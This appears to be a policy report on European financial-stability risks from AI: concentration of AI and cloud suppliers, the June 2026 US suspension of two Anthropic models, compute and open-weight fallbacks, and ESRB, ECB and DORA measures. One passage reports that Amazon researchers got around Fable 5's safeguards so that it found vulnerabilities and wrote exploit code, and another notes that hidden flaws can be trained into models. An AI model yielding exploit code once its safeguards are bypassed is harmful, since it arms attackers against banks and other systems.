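Repairs were slow because someone often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Suppose a bank has 20,000 crashed computers and 100 technicians, and each repair takes ten minutes. Each technician has 200 machines to fix, which takes 33 hours, or about four working days.

CrowdStrike wrote in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) that many systems were back within hours. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before. That count includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so it doesn't show that customers had repaired 99% of the crashed ones. But the number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so by then the remaining damage was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

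An outage can cause a financial crisis only if its effects spread beyond the firms it hits. They can spread through payments, for example. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B €500 million at noon, and B plans to use the money to pay Bank C. If A's computers are down, B has to borrow or pay late, and C may have the same problem an hour later. Lenders who can't tell a technical fault from a shortage of money may then refuse to lend to any of them. Nothing like this happened in July 2024. The outage is strong evidence that one supplier's mistake can disrupt many institutions at once, but it does little to show that such a disruption would bring down a bank.

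### A hundred suppliers or one

If a hundred banks each have their own supplier, and each supplier fails on 1% of days, an average of one bank a day has a failure. If all hundred banks share one supplier that also fails on 1% of days, the average is still one bank a day, because all hundred fail together on one day in a hundred.

The averages hide a large difference in how the failures are spread. If the separate suppliers fail independently, the results are:

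| | Separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Days when at least five banks fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days when all hundred fail | Practically never | 1% |

The banks have many more days when none of them fails if they share a supplier, but they also all fail at once three or four times a year. With separate suppliers, the chance of them all failing on any given day is 0.01 to the power of 100.

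A total failure does more harm than a hundred failures on different days, because people can't switch to another card or borrow cash from a friend when every card has stopped working. A simple way to represent this is to let the harm grow with the square of the number of banks that fail on the same day, so two failures are four times as bad as one. The average daily harm is then about 2 with separate suppliers and 100 with a shared one.

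A shared supplier may be more reliable, because a large security company can afford better engineers than a hundred small ones. That is a good reason to use it. If it fails on only 0.1% of days, each bank's own risk falls by nine-tenths, and a supervisor looking at any one bank would approve of the change. Yet the average harm to the system is 10, five times as much as with separate suppliers. To do less harm than the hundred less reliable suppliers, the shared one would have to fail less often than about once in 14 years.

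The square is only an assumption, and if harm grew more slowly, the shared supplier would compare better. But even five suppliers, rather than a hundred, would reduce the danger. If each served twenty banks and failed independently on 1% of days, the average harm would be 21 instead of 100. The five wouldn't be independent if they all ran on the same company's data centres.

### How few companies supply the AI

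*Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, collects the main public data on financial firms' technology suppliers. Some of the best data come from surveys in which British financial firms named their top three suppliers. The three leading suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the suppliers named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. For cloud services (computing rented in other companies' data centres), the top three accounted for about three-quarters.

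The 44% measures how often firms named a supplier, not how much they used it or what they used it for. But outside companies also implemented 33% of firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022.

The firms rated only 16% of their third-party uses of AI as highly material, or about 5% of all their uses. On that basis, losing a supplier in 2024 would have been only a nuisance for most firms. But the ratings rely on firms' judgement of their own dependence, and much may have changed in the two years since. The same firms ranked dependence on critical suppliers as the second-largest systemic risk from AI, after cyber security.

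Smaller firms may have less choice. A Swiss survey found that many small institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for their AI. More than 90% of the respondents that used AI had chatbots from AI companies.

Counting model suppliers also leaves out dependencies further down the supply chain. The FSB divides the supply of generative AI into chips, computing infrastructure, training data, models and the applications that people use. The supply of chips is the most concentrated. Two banks could buy models from different companies and still both stop working when one cloud company has an outage. The big technology companies increasingly sell several of these layers together, which is convenient but makes it harder to replace just one.

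European authorities were also worried about this by 2026, though their warnings contain fewer numbers. In a June letter to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, the ECB (2026) repeated Lagarde's 2024 point that one failure could hit many firms at once. In the foreword to its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB warned of heavy reliance on a few outside suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), an ECB study from the same month adds that firms can share a risk even if they use AI for different tasks. If one bank used a model to detect fraud and another used the same model to manage investments, both would lose it in the same outage.

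### Could a bank switch to another model?

In one way, an AI outage would be easier to deal with than the CrowdStrike failure. Most banks reach their models over the internet, so if the supplier's service goes down, the banks' own computers keep running. Once the supplier fixes the problem, the banks get the service back without having to send technicians to each computer.

An AI failure could be harder to notice than a computer crash. If an update caused a model to slightly underestimate borrowers' risk of default, banks might approve bad loans for months before enough borrowers missed payments to reveal the mistake.

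How quickly a bank can replace a model depends on what the model does. An employee who uses a chatbot to summarise contracts can switch to another the same afternoon. Replacing a model that helps decide who gets a loan could take months, because the bank has to test the new model on past cases, check that it treats customers lawfully and connect it to the bank's data. AI agents may be even harder to replace, because they work through many of a firm's other programs. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace their AI services.

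Even a good plan for switching providers can fail if every bank has the same one. Suppose one company serves 60 banks, and its rival serves 40 but has room for 50. If the first company's service stops, only 10 of its 60 customers can move to the rival, even if each had successfully tested the switch on its own.

A bank could instead go back to human staff or older software, but it has to keep them ready. After workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection, the ECB (2025) reported that few banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures, and that banks relied instead on their usual controls for statistical models. None of the banks reported using generative AI for credit scoring, however, so they mostly did not yet depend on chatbot companies for these decisions. In a newsletter the same month, the ECB noted that some banks chose EU-based suppliers and made sure they had back-up options.

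Authorities have been asking banks about this more often. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the ECB and others had asked what banks would do if a cloud service or data centre became unavailable at short notice. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* reports that the FSB's June draft guidance also covers supplier concentration and business continuity, but is not meant to become an international standard.

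Breeden, who cited CrowdStrike as an example of a disruptive update, wants authorities to treat simultaneous failures at many firms as more likely. She has asked whether important firms should have completely separate back-up systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions. Separate systems would be expensive, and they would not help if the back-up ran the same faulty software as the main system. A bank could start more cheaply by switching off its AI model for a day to see what stops working.

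An open-weight model on the bank's own computers is probably the best fallback, because no supplier can switch it off remotely. The model would be some months behind the frontier, which hardly matters for most office work but may matter for finding security holes before attackers do. The bank would need the chips and staff to run it.

The comparison with CrowdStrike is weakest when a supplier withdraws a model on purpose, as one did on government orders in June 2026. CrowdStrike wanted its customers working again and helped them recover. After a deliberate cut-off, the supplier may be able to restore the service in minutes but not be allowed to. Better testing, staged updates and the oversight of technology suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) would not prevent such a cut-off. Past outages are also a poor guide to how likely one is, because that depends on politics.

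A bank that contracts with three American AI companies is fairly well protected against a faulty update at one of them, but a single order from the US government could cut off all three.

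## Europe's loss of access to two American AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic switched off two of its models because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. Lagarde draws mainly on this episode in her warning about geopolitics.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and close security holes. The programme had roughly 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

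At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, late at night in Frankfurt, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

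American law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology as an export, even if that person lives in California, so an export control could apply to people in Anthropic's own offices. American export rules usually restrict allies less than rivals, but this order covered any foreign national, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune, so it treated a German bank like a Chinese one. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI.

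The European Commission said on Sunday that it was assessing how the loss of access affected European users, and warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. On Monday Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also said that the episode showed why Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology. Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported that the issue then came up at the G7 summit.

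The practical harm in Europe was probably small. The models had been out for three days, too short a time for a bank to rebuild its lending or fraud checks around them. Firms that had started using Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, or switch to a competitor's model. The episode is good evidence that Europe can lose a model overnight and without warning, but it provides little evidence of what happens when Europe loses a model it depends on.

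### Which model came back, and to whom

In her October speech, Lagarde said that the general-use model had returned after some weeks, while the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. Other accounts give 1 July as the return date for both models, including a notice about the suspension of Claude models that Willison (2026) published.

The documents from the time show why the accounts differ.

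| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to selected security partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | US government approves access for a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | US government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for the approved American organisations, with other partners still waiting |

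On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that exporting either model "no longer required" a licence, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order no longer kept Mythos 5 out of Europe, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that only a set of American organisations had the model back. It was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the approved group consisted of about 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

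The documents of 1 July therefore fit Lagarde's account better than the claim that access to both models had been fully restored. They don't establish which European organisations had regained Mythos 5 by October. AISI, the British government's testing laboratory, later published results for the model, but it is a special case. On 1 October, Lagarde still described European companies' access to the best American models as restricted, according to *EZB/Lagarde*, a Dow Jones report (Bentzien, 2026).

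Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so most of those companies would have lacked it even without the directive. The directive's lasting effect was on the few foreign partners that had been eligible, which still had to wait after the legal ban ended while American organisations got the model back.

### Washington's reasons

The US government had grounds for concern. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who could get around those safeguards completely would have much the same tool. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of them. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

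Anthropic replied that this was a minor gap. In its tests, several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could also write the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government's later conduct is consistent with it. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. A filter against one method should not have satisfied officials if they believed that the safeguards as a whole had failed.

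A ban on foreigners was also a poor match for the problem. An American criminal could have used Amazon's method just as easily, and would have kept access under the order if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The best defence of the order is that the government could use export controls within days and had no law for blocking an unsafe model. Anthropic says it wants such a law, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

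*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. It notes that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

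None of this suggests that Washington was trying to hurt Europe. Europe can therefore lose access to a model as a side effect of an American safety decision, even without a dispute. Such decisions may become more common as models get better at hacking.

The next cut-off could also be easier for Washington. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality. If AI suppliers introduce such controls, they can comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. In June, American customers also lost access to Fable 5, so they too had an interest in a quick settlement.

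### If banks had depended on the models

Lagarde's argument is about a later stage, when almost every financial institution relies on a few models. Suppose a bank's software flags 10,000 suspicious payments a day. An AI model clears 9,500 of them, and 50 employees check the other 500. If the bank loses the model for 18 days, the length of the June controls, it builds up 171,000 unchecked payments. It can hold them, which delays some people's rent and wages, or release them, which lets some of the money go to thieves.

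A single bank in this position has a bad month, but if most large banks use the same model, each is also waiting for money that the others are holding. Trading firms would have a similar problem. A dealer that uses a model to help set bond prices may stop offering to buy bonds until its staff can do the work again. If many dealers stop on the same day, funds that need to sell will find few buyers.

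This chain of events could happen only if the banks used the model for work that can't wait and had no older model or second supplier to turn to. Those conditions were missing in June. An order against only the newest models would leave most of this work running, because older models that can already do tasks such as checking payments would still be available. The danger would come from an order covering all the models of one or more large suppliers.

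Security teams are an exception, because they are competing with attackers who may still have a model as good as the one they lost. According to EFE's *Lagarde* (2026), a Spanish news-agency report, Lagarde concluded that access to frontier models will become a fundamental matter of national security, and that Europe must therefore develop its own AI capabilities. The claim about national security is already hard to dispute for cyber defence, but it is an exaggeration for a chatbot that summarises contracts.

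### The Vienna speech and American leverage

Lagarde had made a broader case in Vienna on 14 September, in her speech *A new age of capital* (ECB, 2026). She predicted that within a few years AI would screen goods at the border, choose which tax returns to audit, dispatch trains, watch hospital patients and clear payments. A supplier country that withdrew access or changed its terms would then affect every sector at once. According to Reuters' *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns* (2026), she called this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe" and said it could come up in talks on tariffs or digital taxes.

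A country can use such leverage without cutting anyone off. Suppose the EU plans a digital tax that would raise €5 billion, mostly from American companies, and losing American AI would cost Europe €2 billion a day. If the tax brings a one-in-ten risk of a 30-day cut-off, the expected cost is €6 billion, and the EU is better off dropping the tax. If Europe has substitutes that can handle most of the same tasks, and a cut-off would therefore cost only €400 million a day, the expected cost falls to €1.2 billion and the tax goes ahead. Even substitutes that are worse than the American models can make the threat too weak to be worth giving in to.

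Lagarde's claim that nobody has held such leverage before is debatable, since Russia supplied much of Europe's gas until 2022. But a bank can't store answers from a model that runs on someone else's computers, as countries can store gas for the winter.

Such a threat would also hurt the United States, because American AI companies earn money in Europe and customers who had seen one cut-off would look for other suppliers. A single order affecting two models led Virkkunen to ask for faster action on European technology. Still, Reuters lists several recent disputes that have damaged trust, including tariffs, American demands to take over Greenland and the withdrawal of American troops from Europe. An American government willing to accept that damage might also accept the loss of AI customers in Europe.

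The figures in the speech show how dependent Europe is. *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each. The computing figures matter more, because what counts as a notable model is a matter of judgement, and Europe could manage with one good model if it had enough computers to run it.

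Lagarde also said that Europe already has too little data-centre capacity to meet its own demand, and that on current trends the gap will grow more than sixfold within a decade. The gap can grow even while Europe adds capacity. For example, if demand rises from 10 units to 30 and capacity rises from 9 to 24, capacity grows more than two and a half times, but the gap grows from 1 unit to 6.

Lagarde put the cost of closing the gap at up to €600 billion over ten years. That is up to €60 billion a year, or about a third of one per cent of the EU's annual output, so Europe could afford it. She compared this cost with a possible productivity gain of up to 4% over the decade, which would be worth more than €700 billion a year by the end. But that gain comes from using AI quickly, and European firms could get much of it with American models, so it is a reason to adopt AI but only partly a reason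 to build it in Europe.

### Why the money goes elsewhere

*Lagarde und Van der Bellen fordern Kapitalmarktunion für KI* (2026), an article by the Austrian news agency APA, reports that Lagarde warned that a lack of finance endangers Europe's technological independence. She and Austria's president, Alexander Van der Bellen, called for a capital markets union, which would let savings and investment move across the EU as easily as they do within one country. Van der Bellen stressed private investment because public budgets are tight.

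European companies borrow mostly from banks, as Euronews (2026) noted in August in its report on an earlier Lagarde speech. Loans suit AI start-ups badly because most of these companies fail and a lender doesn't share in the gains of the few that succeed. Suppose ten start-ups each raise €10 million. Eight fail, one keeps its value, and one becomes worth thirty times as much. A bank that lent to all ten for a year at 5% gets back €21 million of its €100 million, while an investor who bought all ten for the same amount has shares worth €310 million. Europe's markets for this kind of investment are small and mostly national. Different laws in each country also make it harder for a start-up to expand across borders, so it may turn to American investors.

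Lagarde pointed out that American technology companies borrow so much in Europe that they raise costs for other borrowers, and that European pension funds hold many of their shares. *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026) reports her view that European savings finance the American technology boom whether or not Europe takes part in it. This is a separate risk to financial stability, since a fall in American technology shares would hurt European pensions even if every model remained available in Europe.

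Lagarde returned to the subject on 13 October in another speech, the ECB's *The AI opportunity for Europe* (2026).

### What "good enough" would take

In Vienna, Lagarde asked for more European computing capacity and for models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run on European infrastructure.

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter (one of the numbers that the model adjusts as it learns) and every token of training text. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. Take a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and learns from 20 trillion tokens. Training takes

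6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Now suppose that 100 million people, about half the EU's workforce, each use a million tokens a day, which is plausible if they give long tasks to AI agents. Running the model for them takes

2 × 100 billion × 100 million × 1 million = 2 × 10²⁵ operations a day,

which is more than the whole training run. The table assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, draws 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, and costs €2 an hour to rent or €50,000 to buy and house.

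| | Training the model once | Running it for 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 for five weeks | 580,000 all the time |
| Power | 15 megawatts | 870 megawatts |
| Cost | €17 million in rent | €29 billion to buy and house |

Both cost estimates are too low. Failed experiments, further training and salaries could easily multiply the cost of the model by ten or more. Running it would also take more chips, because people tend to work at the same hours and chips are less efficient when they answer many separate users. With three times as many chips, the second column would come to €87 billion and 2.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Owners would also have to replace the chips every few years. But even a model that cost twenty times as much to train would cost much less than the computers that run it, so Lagarde was right to start with data centres.

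Electricity would be a small part of the total cost. Supplying 870 megawatts for a year at €100 per megawatt-hour costs about €760 million. Getting the power to the site is harder, because a new data centre can wait years for a grid connection.

The EU's programmes started well below this scale. In 2025 the EU opened JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 AI chips, or 4% of the number in the table. It also chose 19 sites for "AI factories", computing centres that mainly serve researchers and young companies. The same year, the Commission announced a larger plan to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Five of these would have nearly as many chips as the table lists. JUPITER and the AI factories are useful for training models, but they were not designed to take over the daily AI work of Europe's banks.

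Even a European data centre would depend on foreign companies, since American companies design most AI chips and a Taiwanese company makes them. But this is less dangerous than renting a model. If the United States stopped selling chips, those already in Europe would keep working for years, whereas Europe lost access to Fable 5 the same evening.

The same delay weakens another of Lagarde's proposals, that Europe make itself indispensable to the AI supply chain, as the Dutch company ASML has done with the machines that make advanced chips. At the Vienna event, Sabine Herlitschka, who heads the Austrian branch of the chipmaker Infineon, said that Europe should not be afraid to show such strengths. But if European banks lost access to American models and Europe responded by stopping exports of these machines, American AI would continue to run on existing chips. The threat of stopping exports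 gives Europe bargaining power over years, but would do little to help the banks in the first week.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

Europe can use existing open-weight models instead of waiting for its own. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A bank with an open-weight model ready to use would therefore lose roughly three months of progress if its access to closed models were cut off.

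The bank has to prepare beforehand, though. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on eight chips with 192 gigabytes each. At the price above, a server with eight of these chips costs about €400,000, and a large bank would need many. If every bank tried to buy servers after a cut-off, most would wait months. A bank that ran the model in an American company's cloud would save this money but could lose the cloud service in the same dispute.

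Depending on Chinese models has its own risks, though China's government can't switch off a copy that a bank has already downloaded, and the bank can run it without sending data to China. Chinese companies could stop publishing new versions, and a model that was three months behind would be fifteen months behind a year later if progress continued at the same pace. It is also very hard to rule out that someone has trained a hidden flaw into a model. A bank might accept that risk for summarising documents but not for guarding its payment system. For the payment system, it could use Ergo and accept being another three months behind, or use a European model if one were good enough.

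A European company could train an open-weight model further for far less than it would cost to build one from scratch. But without spare computers, neither that model nor a purely European one would help if Europe lost access to American models. Public money would therefore do more for Europe's resilience if it went first to computing capacity that banks, hospitals and payment systems could use in an emergency, and only then to a model intended to match the most advanced ones.

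### Several suppliers, or a promise from Washington

A contract with a second American supplier would have given a bank a substitute in June, because the order covered only two models from one company. It would not help if an order covered all American suppliers. Suppose a bank can use any of three American suppliers and each is down on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all three are down together on one day in a million. If the US government also cuts off all three on one day in a thousand, the bank's risk of losing them all at once is about a thousand times higher, and adding more American suppliers barely reduces it.

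Contract terms don't prevent a sudden loss of access either. A supplier can promise 90 days' notice, but the June order took effect immediately, and an American company has to obey American law whatever its contracts say.

European governments could instead negotiate access in advance. The United States approved organisations by list for Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the EU could ask for its payment systems and largest banks to be on any such list from the first day. In return, it could offer the security checks that Washington wants. This would be by far the cheapest protection, and the only one that would secure the best models for cyber defence. But a later administration could ignore the promise, which would be least reliable in a serious dispute, when Europe would need it most.

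There is a good case that complete self-sufficiency, the other extreme, would cost too much. Europe would have to duplicate chip design, chip manufacturing and frontier models, and its companies would probably have worse tools in the meantime. If AI raises productivity by 0.4% a year, as Lagarde's upper estimate implies, then forcing everyone to use models six months behind would cost about 0.2% of output, or some €36 billion a year. Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, had recommended the more modest approach of diversifying Europe's supply of AI and avoiding single points of failure.

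"Good enough" capacity makes more sense as insurance. Suppose it costs Europe €10 billion a year more than relying on American data centres, and prevents a loss of €180 billion, or about 1% of annual output, in a general cut-off. It is worth buying if such a cut-off is likely more than once in 18 years. The June order, which covered two models for 18 days, is weak evidence that general cut-offs would be that frequent. But if ordinary customers paid for much of the new capacity, the extra cost might be closer to €2 billion a year, and one cut-off in 90 years would be enough to justify it.

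## The ESRB's cyber warning and the powers of European authorities

Data centres take years to build and won't protect banks from attacks in the meantime. Lagarde's requests to anticipate system-wide risks and update cyber defences addressed this more immediate threat. The ESRB has little power to make anyone act on them, but some other European authorities have more.

### The warning of June 2026

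The ESRB's General Board, which includes the governors of the EU's national central banks, rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June. It adopted a warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, according to the ESRB's press release *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is "of a general nature", so no particular authority has to answer it. The ESRB says that operators of important payment and settlement systems should thoroughly review their cyber security, and that supervisors should check that these systems are adequately protected. Supervisors should also make sure that the boards of financial firms pay for better defences, decide who is responsible and plan their responses in time. It asks central banks and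 other ESRB members to consider frontier models both when they supervise single firms and when they set macroprudential policy.

The ESRB also wants measures that give the EU access to new frontier models. It objects to arrangements that cover only some kinds of institution or some countries, because they would fragment the EU's single market in finance. In its July note, the ESRB wrote that the early access programmes gave American institutions access first and, even after expanding, had not reached every EU country. A deal that put only Europe's largest banks on an American list would also leave coverage uneven, though it would be better than no deal.

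There is no deadline for any of this. The ESRB will reassess the risk every quarter and consider other actions if needed.

### Act or explain

The EU regulation that set up the ESRB in 2010 gives it two main tools, warnings and recommendations. A warning describes a risk, while a recommendation asks particular governments or authorities to act on a risk by a set date. They must then report what they have done or justify doing nothing. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council, where the EU's governments meet. If the recommendation is public, the European Parliament can also invite the ESRB's Chair to present this finding, and the authority concerned can ask to take part in the discussion. The ESRB can't fine anyone or overrule a national authority.

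The duty to act or explain applies only to ESRB recommendations, so an authority that ignores the June warning breaks no rule. The ESRB could follow up with a recommendation.

Recommendations can work without legal force, but slowly. In December 2021 the ESRB recommended that European authorities develop a way to coordinate their response to a large cross-border cyber incident. The resulting framework began operating in 2025, according to Mondaq. If a recommendation on frontier models took as long, it would produce results around 2030.

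The warning may have more influence than its legal status suggests, because the people who adopted it run many of the authorities that have to act on it. The ECB sent its own demands to banks on the day the ESRB published the warning.

### The letters to bank chief executives

Lagarde had announced these letters in a speech in Venice on 17 June, as Stan reported. The ECB sent them on 7 July, signed by its chief bank supervisor. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) asked every significant bank to submit an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to set out the measures the bank would take, who would be responsible for them, what resources those people would have and when they would finish.

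In the short term, banks were to install patches faster and in greater numbers, monitor their systems more closely and check that their suppliers could keep up. In the longer term, they were to replace outdated systems and practise recovering from attacks. Buch told them to assume that attackers would get past their outer defences, and reminded them that they remain fully accountable for risks from outsourced technology services.

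Each bank discusses its plan with its supervisors, who monitor its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans and shares its conclusions with the banks. The comparison could reveal problems that can't be seen in any single plan. For example, if thirty banks intend to call the same security company in an emergency, most of them will have to wait.

Unlike the ESRB, the ECB can turn a request into a binding decision if a bank does too little, and it can fine a bank that disobeys. Bank chief executives therefore had much more reason to read the ECB's letter than the ESRB's warning. But the ECB did not send the letter to small banks, which it does not supervise directly.

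### The test of 109 banks

In Venice, Lagarde also said that the ECB had tested 109 banks against a severe cyberattack and that most of the weaknesses it found had since been fixed. Stan describes this as a test against an AI-powered attack, which is almost certainly a mistake. A Hong Kong report of the speech, 信報財經新聞's *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*, mentions a major cyberattack scenario but no AI in the test. Buch's letter refers to "the 2024 cyber-resilience stress test", which the ECB ran with 109 banks, using a scenario that did not involve AI. The confusion probably arose because Lagarde brought up the test while talking about AI attacks.

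The ECB announced the exercise in January 2024 and published the results on 26 July, a week after the CrowdStrike outage. In the scenario, all of a bank's preventive measures had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of its core systems. The bank had to show how it would activate its crisis plan, inform customers and authorities, keep essential services going by other means and restore its data from back-ups.

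All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents as evidence. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test of their systems, which supervisors checked on site. The ECB did not give banks a pass or fail, and the results did not directly change their capital requirements.

It found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. They needed to prepare for a wider range of attacks, meet their own recovery time targets, assess their dependence on important technology suppliers and better estimate how much an attack would cost them.

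The test is still useful evidence because it assumed the attack had already succeeded, and a bank restores a damaged database the same way whether a person or an AI agent damaged it. But the test did not examine whether banks could detect or stop an attack, which is where faster attackers make the most difference. In July 2026, Buch was still asking banks to fix open findings from the 2024 exercise "without delay".

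Testing banks one at a time also reveals little about the risk of several failing together. Suppose each of the 109 banks suffers a successful severe attack once in ten years and takes five days to recover, and the attacks are independent. The table shows how often three or more banks would be down on the same day at that attack rate and at ten times that rate.

| Successful severe attacks on each bank | Recovery time | Days with at least three banks down |
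|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 5 days | 1 in 2,000 |
| One a year | 5 days | 1 in 5 |
| One a year | 2.5 days | 1 in 25 |

With ten times as many attacks, days with at least three banks down become almost 400 times as common. Recovery tests at individual banks would not reveal this increase, because every bank could get the same result as before. Halving the recovery time removes about four-fifths of those days, so practising recovery is worthwhile even if nobody can predict how many attacks will come. Shared software would make simultaneous failures more common than the table shows.

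In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors about this problem. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that he urged financial firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

### What DORA requires, and of whom

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It requires nearly all financial firms in the EU to manage the risks of their technology, test their systems, report major incidents and control their suppliers. If a supplier supports a critical function, such as payments, the contract must let the firm and its supervisor inspect the supplier, and the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier.

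DORA therefore affects AI developers through their customers' contracts. In its note *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the law firm Goodwin tells technology suppliers to expect more scrutiny of their security and subcontractors.

DORA also allows the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) to directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical. A supplier qualifies if its failure would do widespread damage, important firms rely on it for critical functions, and it would be hard to replace. *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings* (Sikder, 2026) reports that the ESAs designated 19 suppliers in 2025.

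That first list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or CrowdStrike. Google is both a designated supplier and a developer of frontier models, so the ESAs can ask it about both roles. If a bank uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the ESAs can examine how Microsoft runs the service, but they have no direct power over OpenAI.

The ESAs could designate an AI developer as critical later. The obstacle is probably the kind of work banks give to AI, since an AI company can have hundreds of banks as customers and still not be critical if they mostly use it to summarise documents. The ESAs would then designate the company only after banks had started to depend on it for critical work, although it would be easier to set conditions before that.

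It would also give the ESAs less power than a supervisor has over a bank. They can demand information, inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate with an investigation, but they cannot fine it for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier. If a hundred banks depend on it, forcing them to stop would cause the disruption that the authorities want to prevent, so the supplier may not take the threat seriously.

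The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026), a statement of 31 July, suggests that financial firms, among other things, keep a full list of all systems, scan them continuously, automate patches for high-risk systems and rehearse the failure of several systems at once. It also advises having a way to undo automated patches. Firms don't have to follow these examples, and Linklaters (2026) notes that the statement creates no new obligations. The ESAs have also asked critical suppliers how they are dealing with frontier models and plan to cover AI threats in their 2027 inspections.

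| Measure | Who must respond | Deadline | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB warning, June 2026 | Nobody in particular | None | The ESRB can issue a recommendation |
| ESRB recommendation | Named governments or authorities | Set each time | They must justify it |
| ECB letter, July 2026 | Significant banks | 31 October 2026 | The ECB can issue binding orders and then fines |
| ESAs' statement, July 2026 | Nobody, but DORA still applies | None | Supervisors can enforce DORA |
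| Oversight under DORA | Critical suppliers | Set each time | Fines for obstruction, and banks may have to leave |

### Another kind of systemic risk

The AI Act covers AI developers directly, including American companies that offer their models in the EU. It has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act uses this phrase differently from the ESRB, to refer to the large-scale harm that the most capable models might do to health, safety, security or society.

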